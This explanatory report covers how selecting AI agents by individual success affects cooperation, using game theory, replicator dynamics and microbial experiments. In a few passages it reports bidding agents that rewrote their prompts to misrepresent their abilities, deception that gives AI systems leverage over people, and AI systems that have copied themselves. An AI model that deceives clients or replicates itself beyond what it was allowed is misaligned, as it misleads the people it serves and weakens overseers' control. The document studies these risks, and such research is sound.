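# Selecting AI agents for individual fitness: effects on cooperation and social stability

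## What does it mean to select AI agents for individual fitness?

An AI agent is a program, today usually a language model with access to tools, that acts on someone's behalf, for example by searching, booking, buying, writing code or negotiating. Selecting such agents for individual fitness means keeping, copying or discarding each one according to its own success, with no credit for what it does for anyone else. Fitness, a term from biology, is the rate at which copies of an agent, or of its strategy, enter the later population. Some researchers argue that a population that grows this way may come to consist of agents that exploit others, and that capable exploiters may damage the groups, markets or institutions they enter. Others think the biological analogy is misleading. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote about the evolution of machines as early as 1863, four years after Darwin published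 *On the Origin of Species*, as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recall in *The Selfish Machine*.

In a hypothetical case, 200 people each run an assistant that looks for medical appointments through the same booking service. The service can answer 1,000 requests a minute and slows down for everyone beyond that. Most of the assistants check once a minute and back off when the service is busy. Then one owner instructs her assistant to retry at once and keep several requests open, and she gets appointments sooner. She posts the instructions on a forum, other people copy them, and owners whose assistants kept finding no appointments drop their old setups. A month later, most of the assistants flood the service, which spends much of its capacity turning requests away, and the typical owner waits longer than before. No owner meant to harm the service and no assistant learned anything; only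 the mix of instructions in use changed.

### Three conditions for natural selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin published a three-part test for natural selection in 1970 and reworded it in 1978. Both versions appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*. Individuals must differ from one another (variation), offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants must leave different numbers of offspring (differential reproduction). The booking assistants meet all three conditions. They differ in how hard they retry, a pasted instruction carries that behaviour to a new owner, and more people copy the instructions that win appointments. The test requires similarity across generations, which can occur without genes or exact copying.

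In 1978 Lewontin required traits to be heritable, whereas in 1970 he required fitness itself to be heritable, so that the offspring of successful parents are successful too. Aggressive retrying could pass intact from owner to owner, but the success it brings would be much less heritable, because its advantage shrinks as others adopt it.

Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee that a population changes. If each of two variants does better when it is rare, the population can settle at a stable mix. Or copying can undo what selection does. The Price equation, which tracks how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next, keeps these two influences apart:

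change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is the trait, such as the number of times an assistant retries. Relative fitness, w, is the number of copies an assistant leaves divided by the population average, and Δz is the change in the trait from an assistant to its copies. The covariance measures selection, and the other term measures how copying changes the trait. Suppose half the assistants retry 4 times and leave half a copy each on average, while the other half retry 12 times and leave one and a half. If the copies are exact, the average rises from 8 retries to 10. If everyone who copies a setup also trims two retries from it, the average stays at 8. In the philosopher Samir Okasha's view, such a population still undergoes natural selection but doesn't evolve.

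In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set out to meet Lewontin's conditions. They gave populations of twenty language-model agents arithmetic problems to solve for currency, removed the agents that went bankrupt, and replaced them with new agents whose instructions were reworded copies of a profitable agent's. They also ran a neutral version with variation and heredity but no selection, removing two agents at random each round and picking the parents at random. The neutral populations' average accuracy still rose from 38% to 67% over 25 rounds. With only ten runs, that change was not statistically significant, but the researchers could not rule out that the rewording step itself favours more careful instructions. Without a control like this, it is hard to tell selection from a bias in the copying.

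### What passes from one agent to the next

Several things can play the role for AI agents that genes play in animals. The most fundamental is a model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds to any input. Another is the ordinary code around the model, including the tools it can call, its memory, and the rule for handling failed requests. A third is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before any task. Sometimes the heritable thing is only a user's choice of model and instructions. If a person sees a colleague do well with a certain model and instruction and switches to both, that combination gains a larger share of the population, even though no weights have changed.

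Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, includes still looser ways for AIs to inherit traits. Developers modify an earlier version, agents imitate other agents, and even a model trained from scratch inherits something when its developers reuse an architecture, dataset or training environment that worked before. Some of these routes are faster than others. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that changes to prompts and to the code around a model can alter behaviour even faster than changes to its weights.

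The choice of which of these is heritable limits what a study can find. In the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, every agent ran on the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and only the system prompt passed from parent to offspring. Selection could therefore reach only behaviours that some prompt would elicit from this model. If such a population never turned to exploitation, Anthropic's training of the model might be the reason, and the result would be little evidence about a population in which the weights also vary.

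Heredity in AI is also messier than in animals. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. In the clearest biological cases, traits pass from parents to offspring in small steps. AI developers routinely borrow across lineages, and they design large changes with some idea of their effects. On their view, natural selection weakens as lineages mix. That seems right for whole AI systems, whose ancestry soon becomes impossible to trace, but less right for a single portable piece such as the booking instruction. That instruction spreads by being copied across lineages, so it spreads faster when people borrow more freely.

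Who does the selecting also matters. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people impose the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which success in an open environment determines what persists. The booking case falls between the two, because people do all the copying, but each considers only their own appointments and nobody sets a criterion for the whole population.

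### Selection, learning, self-revision and instructions

An AI agent can become more selfish without any selection among agents, and researchers study several of these routes under similar names.

Selection differs from reinforcement learning, a form of training in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward. That process changes a single agent, whereas selection can change a population even if each agent in it stays fixed for its whole life. Hammond and colleagues similarly compare gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's weights during training, to the development of a single organism. They compare evolution to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. However, they use the term "selection pressure" more broadly than this report does, since they also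 apply it to gradient descent. They also warn against equating selection with competition, which can be fierce even where nothing adapts.

Reinforcement learning and selection can favor different behavior. Suppose an assistant's own flood of requests causes much of the booking service's slowdown. A reinforcement learner receives less reward because of the slowdown, so it may learn to hold back. Selection, however, depends on how assistants perform relative to one another. A slowdown that affects all of them equally doesn't change their ranking, so the aggressive setup keeps spreading. Evidence that learning agents restrain themselves is therefore weak evidence that selection would preserve restraint. Evidence that they learn to exploit is also weak evidence that selection would spread exploitation, because a learner may discover it in an environment where nobody would ever copy it.

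Self-revision is a different process again, in which an agent looks at its results and rewrites its own instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues contrast their work with an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026), in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the outcome and rewrote their prompts. Those agents ended up misrepresenting their abilities to win more work. Their behavior depended heavily on the model's understanding of its situation. That understanding played no part in the simulated market, where nobody told the agents how the market paid and they had no feedback or memory. So a model with a firm disposition against deceit might never write itself a deceptive instruction, but its users could still spread one that a person wrote or that a rewording introduced by accident.

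Finally, an experimenter can prompt an agent to be selfish. This is a good way to find out what a selfish agent can do and how much harm it causes, but it is not evidence that such agents would arise or spread, because the experimenter supplied the selfishness.

In practice these processes combine. A company may train dozens of candidate agents by reinforcement learning and keep the best, after which users choose among the products and edit the prompts. The resulting behaviour doesn't show which process produced it. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, which is fair as far as the danger goes. They still distinguish between origins, writing that the cases in which AI systems have already copied themselves are "not yet a consequence of evolution". The origin matters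 to anyone who wants to predict or prevent a behaviour. A developer can retrain a model that learned a bad habit, but retraining does little if the market rewards users for putting the habit back.

### Selfish in effect, whatever the motive

Biologists define altruism by its consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, an organism behaves altruistically when it increases others' expected number of offspring and reduces its own, whatever its intentions. Sterile worker ants are altruistic in this sense, even though they presumably don't intend to help. Similarly, a vervet monkey that keeps quiet when it sees a predator is selfish, whatever its intentions, because it draws less attention to itself and still benefits from the alarm calls of others. Hendrycks explicitly applies this definition to AI, so an AI that is "selfish" in his sense need not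 have selfish intent.

A selfish agent is one whose behaviour raises its own payoff or spread while leaving others worse off. The aggressive booking assistant meets this definition because of one added line of text. Its payoff goes to the owner, who gets the appointments, and its setup spreads because owners like the result.

Both halves of the definition are necessary. Without "at others' expense", every agent that people choose to copy would be selfish, and the claim that selection produces selfish agents would be true by definition. Hendrycks comes close to this when he says that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless is often behaving selfishly. The person does lose out, but by that test a tractor that replaces a farmworker would be selfish too. Boudry and Friederich give the example of breeders who favour docile animals and so spread the genes for docility. One can call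 those genes "selfish" in a technical and harmless sense, but that doesn't make the animals selfish.

Self-interest can also lead to cooperation. Suppose the booking service blocks heavy users, or assistants swap unwanted slots and stop dealing with any that never return the favour. An assistant that limits its requests and trades fairly may then get its owner more appointments than one that floods the service. Selection by individual success would spread such an assistant. Although it serves only its owner, it isn't selfish in the sense that matters here. Biologists have long recognised this kind of reciprocity as one way helpful behaviour evolves.

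### The chain of claims

The booking service is an example of a social dilemma, where each party gains by taking more or contributing less, but all do better if enough hold back. At first, a cooperative norm kept the service working. Such a norm is a shared pattern of restraint that group members expect of one another and may enforce, and here it was to back off when the service was busy. Every assistant in the story does what its owner wants, before and after the change. Hammond and colleagues stress that aligning each agent with its own user does not help when the users' interests conflict.

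Hendrycks has made the best-known case for worrying about individual selection. The argument is that selection acts on each agent's individual success, and exploiting others increases that success, so exploiters spread. They then enter groups that depend on restraint, and those groups fail. Biologists call a simple version of this "subversion from within", in which a single selfish mutant appears in a group of altruists and out-reproduces them, and its descendants eventually take over.

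Each link can fail while the others hold. Selection may not act on individual success, for instance if a company judges its agents by their team's performance, or if owners keep their successful instructions to themselves. Exploitation may not benefit an agent, because the service blocks it or because other agents refuse to deal with exploiters. Even where exploitation is beneficial on average, exploiters may not spread. The claim that selfish agents displace altruists assumes that altruists help selfish agents as often as they help each other. When altruists mostly meet other altruists, they can displace the selfish agents instead.

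The later links depend on the group. Exploiters may be common in one setting but never enter another, or they may enter and gain nothing from behaviour that worked elsewhere. A group may also take in a few exploiters and keep working despite the harm they do. A booking service with ten aggressive assistants among two hundred might only run a little slower, while one with fifty might stop working. The number a service can handle depends on its capacity and on how aggressive each assistant is.

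## Why can selection favour defection even when everyone loses?

The booking service slowed down for everyone as the aggressive setup spread, and the setup kept spreading anyway. A public goods game, a standard model of a social dilemma, behaves the same way and is simple enough to solve by hand. Each member of a group of n either contributes one unit to a common pool or keeps it. A multiplier k enlarges the pool, and all n members share the result equally, including those who put nothing in. If n_c members contribute, each member earns

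payoff = n_c × k/n, plus 1 for a defector

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses this version, with k = 2, for populations of language-model agents. In a group of four, everyone earns 2 if all contribute. If one member defects, the three contributors earn 1.5 each and the defector earns 2.5. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 1.

A player that contributes 1 gets back k/n from its own contribution, here 0.5, whatever the others do. Defecting therefore always gains the player 0.5, but it reduces the group's total payoff by k − 1, here 1. The dilemma exists only when k is between 1 and n. If k is below 1, contributing reduces the group's total payoff, and if k is above n, a contributor gets back more than it put in.

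### Selection in a large population

Now suppose that a share x of a very large population contributes, and that groups form at random. An agent's n − 1 partners then include (n − 1)x contributors on average, so contributors and defectors can expect to earn

f_C = (k/n) × [1 + (n − 1)x]

f_D = (k/n) × (n − 1)x + 1

*Evolutionary multiplayer games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) derives the equivalent result by summing over every possible group. The sum reduces to a simple average because each contribution adds the same amount to the pool.

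Replicator dynamics turn these payoffs into a prediction about the population. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average, f̄, so x′ = x(f_C − f̄), where x′ is the rate at which x changes. Since f̄ = x·f_C + (1 − x)·f_D, this is the same as x′ = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D). The income from other people's contributions, (k/n) × (n − 1)x, appears in both payoffs and cancels. What remains is

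x′ = −x(1 − x)(1 − k/n)

If k is smaller than n, this is negative for every mix of the two strategies. Contributors decline until none are left, unless the population contains no defectors to begin with. Meanwhile the average payoff is 1 + x(k − 1), which falls along with x. With k = 2 and groups of four, the decline looks like this:

| Share contributing | A contributor earns | A defector earns | Population average |
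| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1.85 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 1.15 | 1.10 |

By the last row, defectors earn less than contributors did in the first. The damage, like the booking service's slowdown, falls equally on both types, so it cancels in the equations and doesn't reduce the defectors' advantage over contributors.

Traulsen and Hauert (2008) explain in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* that the replicator equation also follows if individuals imitate better-performing behaviour with a probability proportional to the expected gain. Owners who copy one another's assistants could fit that description, at least roughly.

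The advantage of defecting also grows with group size. With k still at 2, it is 0.5 in groups of four and about 0.97 in groups of 64, where a contributor gets back only one thirty-second of a unit. Starting from 99% contributors, their share falls to half after about 9.2 units of the model's time in groups of four and about 4.7 in groups of 64. This assumes that a larger group divides the same benefit among more members. But if one agent's repair to shared software is worth 0.5 to every user, however many there are, then k grows in proportion to n and the advantage of defecting stays at 0.5.

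### Evolutionary stability

John Maynard Smith and George Price, who introduced evolutionary game theory in the 1970s, asked which strategies could resist invasion once they were common. For games between two players, write E(S, T) for the payoff to an agent playing S against an agent playing T. Then S is an evolutionarily stable strategy if, for every alternative T, either

E(S, S) > E(T, S)

or

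E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

A rare T mostly meets S, so it fails to spread if it does worse against S than S does against itself. If the two do equally well against S, the outcome depends on the occasional meetings with T, and S must do better against T than T does against itself to keep T from spreading. In larger groups, S must earn more than T on average whenever T's share of the population is above zero but small enough.

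Defection in the public goods game passes this test. In a population of defectors, a lone contributor in a group of four earns 0.5, while the rest of the population averages 1. Contribution fails the test, since a lone defector among contributors earns 2.5 while the rest of the population averages 2. Defection is therefore stable even though it leaves everyone with half of what they would earn if all contributed, because stability depends only on whether a strategy resists rare alternatives, not on how well the population does.

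It also doesn't imply that a population will ever reach the strategy. Some games have two stable strategies, and the starting mix determines which one takes over.

### Chance and the strength of selection

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, in which the better strategy always gains. In a population of a hundred users, a poor setup can spread because a few people happen to copy it. Biologists call such random changes drift, and modellers include them by specifying individual copying events.

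In the Moran process, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its copy replaces an individual chosen at random. Fitness is 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff from the game and w, between 0 and 1, is the selection intensity. The game has no influence at w = 0, and fitness equals payoff at w = 1. At w = 1, selection against contributors gets stronger as the average payoff falls. A defector's fitness is 1.25 times a contributor's when nearly everyone contributes (2.5 against 2) and twice a contributor's when nearly everyone defects (1 against 0.5), although the gap is 0.5 in both cases.

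The Fermi rule is closer to what users of AI agents might do. Agent i looks at a randomly chosen agent j and adopts its strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(π_j − π_i)))

The function comes from statistical physics, and *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) introduced β into evolutionary games as an inverse "temperature of selection". At β = 0, an agent has a 50% chance of switching, whatever the payoffs. At β = 1, if defectors earn 0.5 more than contributors, a contributor who compares payoffs with a defector switches 62% of the time, and a defector who compares payoffs with a contributor switches 38% of the time. At β = 10, these figures become 99.3% and 0.7%.

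How much does this matter for the dilemma? If the game had no influence at all, a single mutant in a population of N would eventually take over with probability 1/N. A common convention, used for example in *Stochasticity and evolutionary stability*, is that selection favours a mutant whose chance of taking over is higher than that. In the linear public goods game, the payoff gap is the same for every mix, and for such games Traulsen and Hauert give an exact formula for the Fermi rule:

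chance of taking over = (1 − e^(−βv)) / (1 − e^(−βvN))

Here v is the mutant's payoff advantage, which is negative for a contributor. In a population of 100 that plays in groups of four with k = 2, a mutant with no payoff advantage or disadvantage would take over 1% of the time. At β = 1, a single defector takes over about 40% of the time, while a single contributor has practically no chance. At β = 0.01, a defector's chance is about 1.3% and a contributor's is about 0.8%. If both kinds of mutant appeared rarely and equally often at this lower β, the population would consist entirely of defectors about 62% of the time and entirely of contributors about 38% of the time. The same game can therefore lead to almost certain defection or to something not far from an even split, depending on how closely copying follows payoff.

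Drift also makes the classical test for stability less reliable in finite populations. Gokhale and Traulsen note that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strategy to be stable in a small population, and is necessary but not sufficient in a large one.

Under the Fermi rule, larger stakes have the same effect as stronger selection. If every payoff is multiplied by λ, the exponent becomes −βλ(π_j − π_i), the same as with a selection intensity of βλ. Raising the stakes a hundredfold at β = 0.01 therefore increases the lone defector's chance from 1.3% to 40%. In the replicator equation, multiplying the payoffs only makes the population move faster along the same path. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, analysed the effect of larger stakes on four strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two-player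 counterpart of the public goods game. In all 80 parameter settings they tried, unconditional defectors made up a larger share of the population at the largest payoffs than at the smallest.

This equivalence makes selection intensities hard to compare across studies. Willis and colleagues rescale payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and set β to 1. Payoffs in their four-player game originally run from 0.5 to 2.5, so the rescaling has the same effect as halving β. The equivalence depends on how owners decide whom to copy. If they copy whoever did best, by whatever margin, rescaling payoffs would not change whom they copy.

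### Games in which contributing can pay

Defection wins in the linear game because its advantage never changes. In many real dilemmas it does change. Willis and colleagues also use a collective risk game, in which a group avoids a disaster only if at least m of its n members contribute. If enough do, every member receives k, and defectors keep their 1 either way. A contribution is then decisive if exactly m − 1 of the other members contribute. In that case it earns its owner k at a cost of 1, and in all other cases it is wasted. With random groups, the average advantage of contributing is

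f_C − f_D = k × P(exactly m − 1 of the other n − 1 contribute) − 1

Suppose that one contributor is enough for a group of four, and k = 2. In a population of defectors, a lone contributor earns 2. Its three partners earn 3 each, but they are a tiny part of a population that otherwise earns 1, so contribution spreads. In a population of contributors, who earn 2, a lone defector earns 3, so defection spreads. The two strategies settle into a stable mix with about 21% contributors, where both earn 2 on average.

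*Why humans might help strangers* describes the two-player version, the snowdrift game, in which a snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers. Each would prefer that the other cleared it, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. Contributing is therefore the best response to a partner who won't, and it can persist without kinship or repeated meetings.

This outcome is much better than universal defection, but not the best available. The average payoff would be about 2.4 if half the population contributed. Selection keeps the share of contributors well below half because contributors alone give up payoff to save their groups, and each receives only a quarter of the benefit.

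A threshold alone doesn't guarantee coexistence, either. If a group of four needs two contributors and k is still 2, a contribution is decisive at most four times in nine. It therefore returns less than 0.9 on average for a cost of 1, and contributors die out as they do in the linear game. With k = 3, contributing yields a net benefit when between about 16% and 55% of the population contributes. A population that starts above 16% settles at about 55%, and one that starts below 16% loses all its contributors. In a small population, drift could move the share of contributors across 16% in either direction.

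Larger groups make cooperation harder here too. When 64 players need 32 contributors, a single contribution is decisive at most about 10% of the time, so k would have to exceed roughly 10. All these figures are for a single round among randomly matched agents. Repeated play, reputation and non-random matching can change the result, even in the linear game.

### When selection destroys the population

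In the models so far, the population never shrinks, so defectors go on being copied even when they end up earning only 1 each. Such a population can survive even the complete destruction of a resource, as a third game used by Willis and colleagues shows. Players harvest from a shared stock that regrows. If everyone shows restraint, each earns 40 over 20 rounds. If everyone harvests intensively from the start, each earns 4 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because the stock never recovers. The next generation still has 512 simulated users, and they start again with a full stock.

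Extinction becomes possible when payoffs affect population size. If the population in the four-player public goods game can maintain its numbers only while the average payoff is at least 1.2, it begins to shrink when fewer than 20% contribute. Defectors still earn 0.5 more than contributors at that point, so selection keeps favouring defection while the population dies out. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide, which *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* defines as adaptation that compromises a population's own persistence. It occurs in many ecological models, but few researchers have looked for it in living organisms.

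*A multi-scale eco-evolutionary model of cooperation* models soil microbes that release enzymes, which turn organic matter into food for any cell nearby. A mutant that makes less enzyme has more energy for growth and gets just as much food. In a large, isolated and well-mixed population, selection therefore always reduces enzyme production, until there is too little food and the population goes extinct. In smaller populations, drift sometimes prevents these mutants from spreading.

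*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* proves a similar result for a vessel with a constant inflow of nutrients and outflow of culture. Enzyme producers can persist there alone, but even a very small number of cheaters eventually drives both types extinct. The ratio of producers to cheaters keeps falling until there are too few producers to sustain either type.

Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, tried this with the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. They fed the cells gelatin, a protein the cells can use only after enzymes called proteases break it down. The ordinary strain releases these enzymes. The cheater was a mutant that cannot respond to the chemical signal that triggers their production. On gelatin, the mutant barely grew by itself. Mixed with the ordinary strain in a flask, it rose from 1% to 4.3% of the cells in 36 hours, so it benefited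 from enzymes it did not make.

The main experiment used a 100-millilitre vessel. After an initial growth phase, a pump supplied fresh medium at 12 millilitres an hour while culture flowed out, so the bacteria had to double about every 5.8 hours to maintain their numbers. In two trials with the ordinary strain alone, the population dropped at first and then held steady for the rest of the eight days. In four other trials, 10% of the starting cells were cheaters. In three of these, cheaters rose to about 80% of the population and cell density fell below the detection limit.

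The fourth trial also ended at a very low density, but the share of cheaters fell. Lynn and colleagues attribute the differences between the trials to new mutations, so the theory predicted what happened to the whole population better than what happened to each strain. The starting share of cheaters was also high. In the trials that began with only the ordinary strain, mutants that made no protease arose on their own and reached 3% and 5% by the end. The trials lasted eight days, which was too short to show whether these mutants would eventually have caused a collapse too.

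The outflow was essential to the result. Lynn and colleagues point out that in an ordinary flask, cheaters can halt a population's growth but will not eliminate it. Selection for defection leads to extinction only if agents cannot survive without the shared good and something keeps removing them. The owners of the booking assistants are safer because they can telephone the clinic if the service fails.

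Cheating can make populations of another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, collapse, but it can also limit itself. When the cells starve, thousands gather and a minority turn into hardy spores. Some mutants form few spores alone but more than their share when mixed with ordinary cells. According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, such cheaters have repeatedly spread quickly in laboratory experiments, sometimes causing population crashes and even extinctions. But *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development* (Hoang, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports that a mutant that fails to send one short-range signal could cheat only if the initial mixture contained enough ordinary cells. Such a cheater loses its advantage as it displaces the cells it exploits, which limits its spread but does not ensure that enough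 cooperators remain for the population to recover.

Baker's yeast is a clearer case of coexistence. Some strains make an enzyme, invertase, that splits table sugar into simpler sugars just outside the cell. The producer captures only about 1% of these, and the rest drifts away to other cells. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes an experiment by Gore and colleagues in which producers competed with a strain that makes no invertase. In most cases the two settled into a stable mix. This may be because a little extra sugar helps a hungry cell more than a well-fed one. The 1% that producers keep can outweigh the burden of making the enzyme when producers are rare and food is scarce, but the burden matters more when producers are common and all the cells are well fed.

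However, *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* explains that yeast producers can take over, coexist with cheaters, or be completely displaced by them. The outcome depends on how much of a cell's resources the enzyme takes to make and how much of the sugar its producer captures.

A population can be more productive with some cheaters than with none. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that yeast can do best as a mixture of cheaters and cooperators. The same is true of the collective risk game, because once a group has reached its threshold, each additional contributor gives up 1 without benefiting the group.

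## When does individual selection sustain cooperation?

Contributors do worse than defectors in the linear public goods game because, in random groups, they get no more from others' contributions than defectors do. If contributors mostly share groups with other contributors, they get more, and contributing can earn the higher payoff. Individual selection favors whichever strategy has the higher payoff, and that depends on who meets whom and what they know about each other.

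### How much assortment cooperation needs

Cooney, Allen and Veller (2015), in *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process*, define assortment, r, as a difference between two probabilities: the chance that a contributor's partner contributes, minus the chance that a defector's partner does. It is 0 if groups form at random and 1 if the two types never mix. Adding r to the payoffs of the public goods game gives

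f_C − f_D = k/n − 1 + r × k(n − 1)/n

The first part, k/n − 1, is what a contributor gains or loses from its own contribution. The rest is the extra income it gets from having more contributors among its partners than a defector has. Contributors spread if the total is above zero. With k = 2, r must exceed 1/3 in groups of four and about 0.49 in groups of 64. As groups grow, the threshold approaches 1/k, or one half here.

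Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, count contributing partners instead. In a group of four, a contributor earns more than a defector only if it has, on average, more than one extra contributor among its three partners. In a group of 64, it needs more than 31 extra among its 63 partners. Suppose half the population contributes and r = 0.5. Then 75% of a contributor's partners contribute, but only 25% of a defector's do. In groups of four, the contributor earns about 1.63 and the defector about 1.38.

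Assortment can also be negative. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine a population where every group has exactly one contributor. If k = 5 and n = 4, each contributor gets back 1.25 from the 1 it puts in, so contributing is profitable. But each of its partners also gets 1.25 and keeps its own 1, for a total of 2.25, so contributors still die out. A mild version of this occurs in any small population, because a contributor cannot be its own partner. For a population of N, *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) shows that selection favors contributors when k > n(N − 1)/(N − n). With 20 agents in groups of four, k must exceed 4.75, compared with 4 in an infinite population.

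A single number for assortment is enough only when the game is linear. In the collective risk game with k = 3, where a group of four needs two contributors, suppose contributors are rare and r = 0.2. One contributor in five might be in a group of only contributors, while the rest are alone among defectors. Contributors then earn 0.6 on average, less than the 1 that defectors keep. Or each of a contributor's partners might have an independent 20% chance of contributing. About 49% of contributors then have at least one contributing partner, and contributors overall earn about 1.46 on average. So contributors die out in the first population and spread in the second, even though r is the same. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) makes the general point that in nonlinear games altruism can spread from rarity at modest levels of relatedness.

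### Nowak's five rules

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) uses a simpler exchange, in which a cooperator loses c so that someone else gains b, and a defector does nothing. If b is larger than c, everyone does better when all cooperate, but defectors do better than cooperators when individuals meet at random and only once. Nowak lists five mechanisms that can reverse the defectors' advantage and derives a condition for each.

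| Mechanism | Condition | With b = 3 and c = 1 | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kin selection | relatedness > c/b | Relatedness above 1/3 | Relatives interact and tend to share a strategy |
| Direct reciprocity | chance of another round > c/b | Chance above 1/3 | The same pair meets again, remembers the last move and makes no mistakes |
| Indirect reciprocity | chance of knowing a partner's reputation > c/b | Chance above 1/3 | Reputations are accurate, and either good or bad |
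| Network reciprocity | b/c > number of neighbours | Fewer than 3 neighbours | Weak selection in a large population, with neighbours competing to fill each vacancy |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + group size/number of groups | Group size less than twice the number of groups | Weak selection, with many groups that rarely split and no migration |

The kin selection rule is known as Hamilton's rule. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and cousins 1/8, so at these values of b and c, selection favours helping a sibling but not a cousin. Nowak derives the rule by assuming that an agent has a fraction r of its interactions with relatives that use the same strategy and the rest with random members of the population. This is the same assortment as in the public goods game. Assortment depends on who interacts with whom, so under this rule selection doesn't favour helping among a thousand identical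 copies of an AI agent if they interact with everyone at random.

### Repeated meetings

For direct reciprocity, Nowak compares unconditional defection with tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. If w is the chance of another round, a pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. With b = 3 and c = 1, two tit-for-tat players each earn 2 per round, for an average total of 2/(1 − w), and two defectors earn nothing. A defector that meets tit-for-tat earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while its partner loses 1.

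Tit-for-tat can resist defectors once it is common if 2/(1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3. This is much weaker than saying that it will spread:

| Chance of another round | Average rounds | Two tit-for-tat players earn | A defector earns from tit-for-tat | Share of tit-for-tat needed to spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 | 33% |
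| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 6% |

Defection remains evolutionarily stable at every value of w below 1, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses 1 in each first round and gains nothing later. Repetition can therefore protect cooperation much more easily than it can start it. A little assortment lets cooperation start. At w = 0.9, rare tit-for-tat players spread if just over 5% of their meetings are with their own kind, whereas unconditional cooperators in one-off meetings would need more than 33%.

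A more serious weakness is that tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they can keep punishing each other for a long time. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by cooperating with probability 1 − c/b (2/3 in this example) after a defection. Another strategy, win-stay lose-shift, repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. According to Nowak, tit-for-tat is good at starting cooperation among defectors, but win-stay lose-shift is better at maintaining it.

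*Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found that populations in evolutionary simulations ended up cooperating when players could predict each other well enough, and defecting otherwise. Which form of reciprocity does best also depends on the competition. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

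### Reputation and its rules

Indirect reciprocity can work between agents that never meet again. In Nowak's model, cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors. If q is the chance that a cooperator knows another agent's reputation, a cooperator earns b − c from another cooperator, and a defector earns b(1 − q) from a cooperator. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 1.5. The cooperator earns more whenever q > c/b, which has the same form as the rule for direct reciprocity. Defection again remains stable once it is common, unless reputations are always known.

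The simple condition leaves out how agents acquire their reputations. If observers treat every refusal to help as bad, an agent that refuses to help a known defector, as the strategy requires, damages its own reputation. Under a rule called stern-judging, refusing to help a bad agent earns a good reputation and helping one earns a bad reputation. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) found that this rule emerged in an evolutionary model. However, the model included selection at more than one level, so it is weak evidence about what individual selection alone would produce.

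In *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms*, Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues (2017) let selection act on individual payoffs, so agents with higher payoffs were more likely to pass on their norms. Each agent judged the others by one of 16 possible norms, which label four acts as good or bad: helping a good agent, helping a bad one, refusing a good one and refusing a bad one. Agents helped those they considered good. At first, a strict norm under which only helping good agents counts as good survived against the defectors. More tolerant norms, under which helping anyone is good, later replaced it. Agents with the stern-judging norm were at most a temporary majority.

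The researchers then removed one norm at a time. Cooperation did not evolve if they removed either the strict norm or a simple norm that approves all help and condemns all refusals. Both norms were in the minority once cooperation was established, so it would be hard to tell from the final population how much cooperation had depended on them. If agents can also make mistakes, cooperation requires a third norm as well, one that condemns only refusals to help a good agent. These norms require observers to know who did what, and a capable exploiter that can change its identity might escape a bad reputation.

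### Networks

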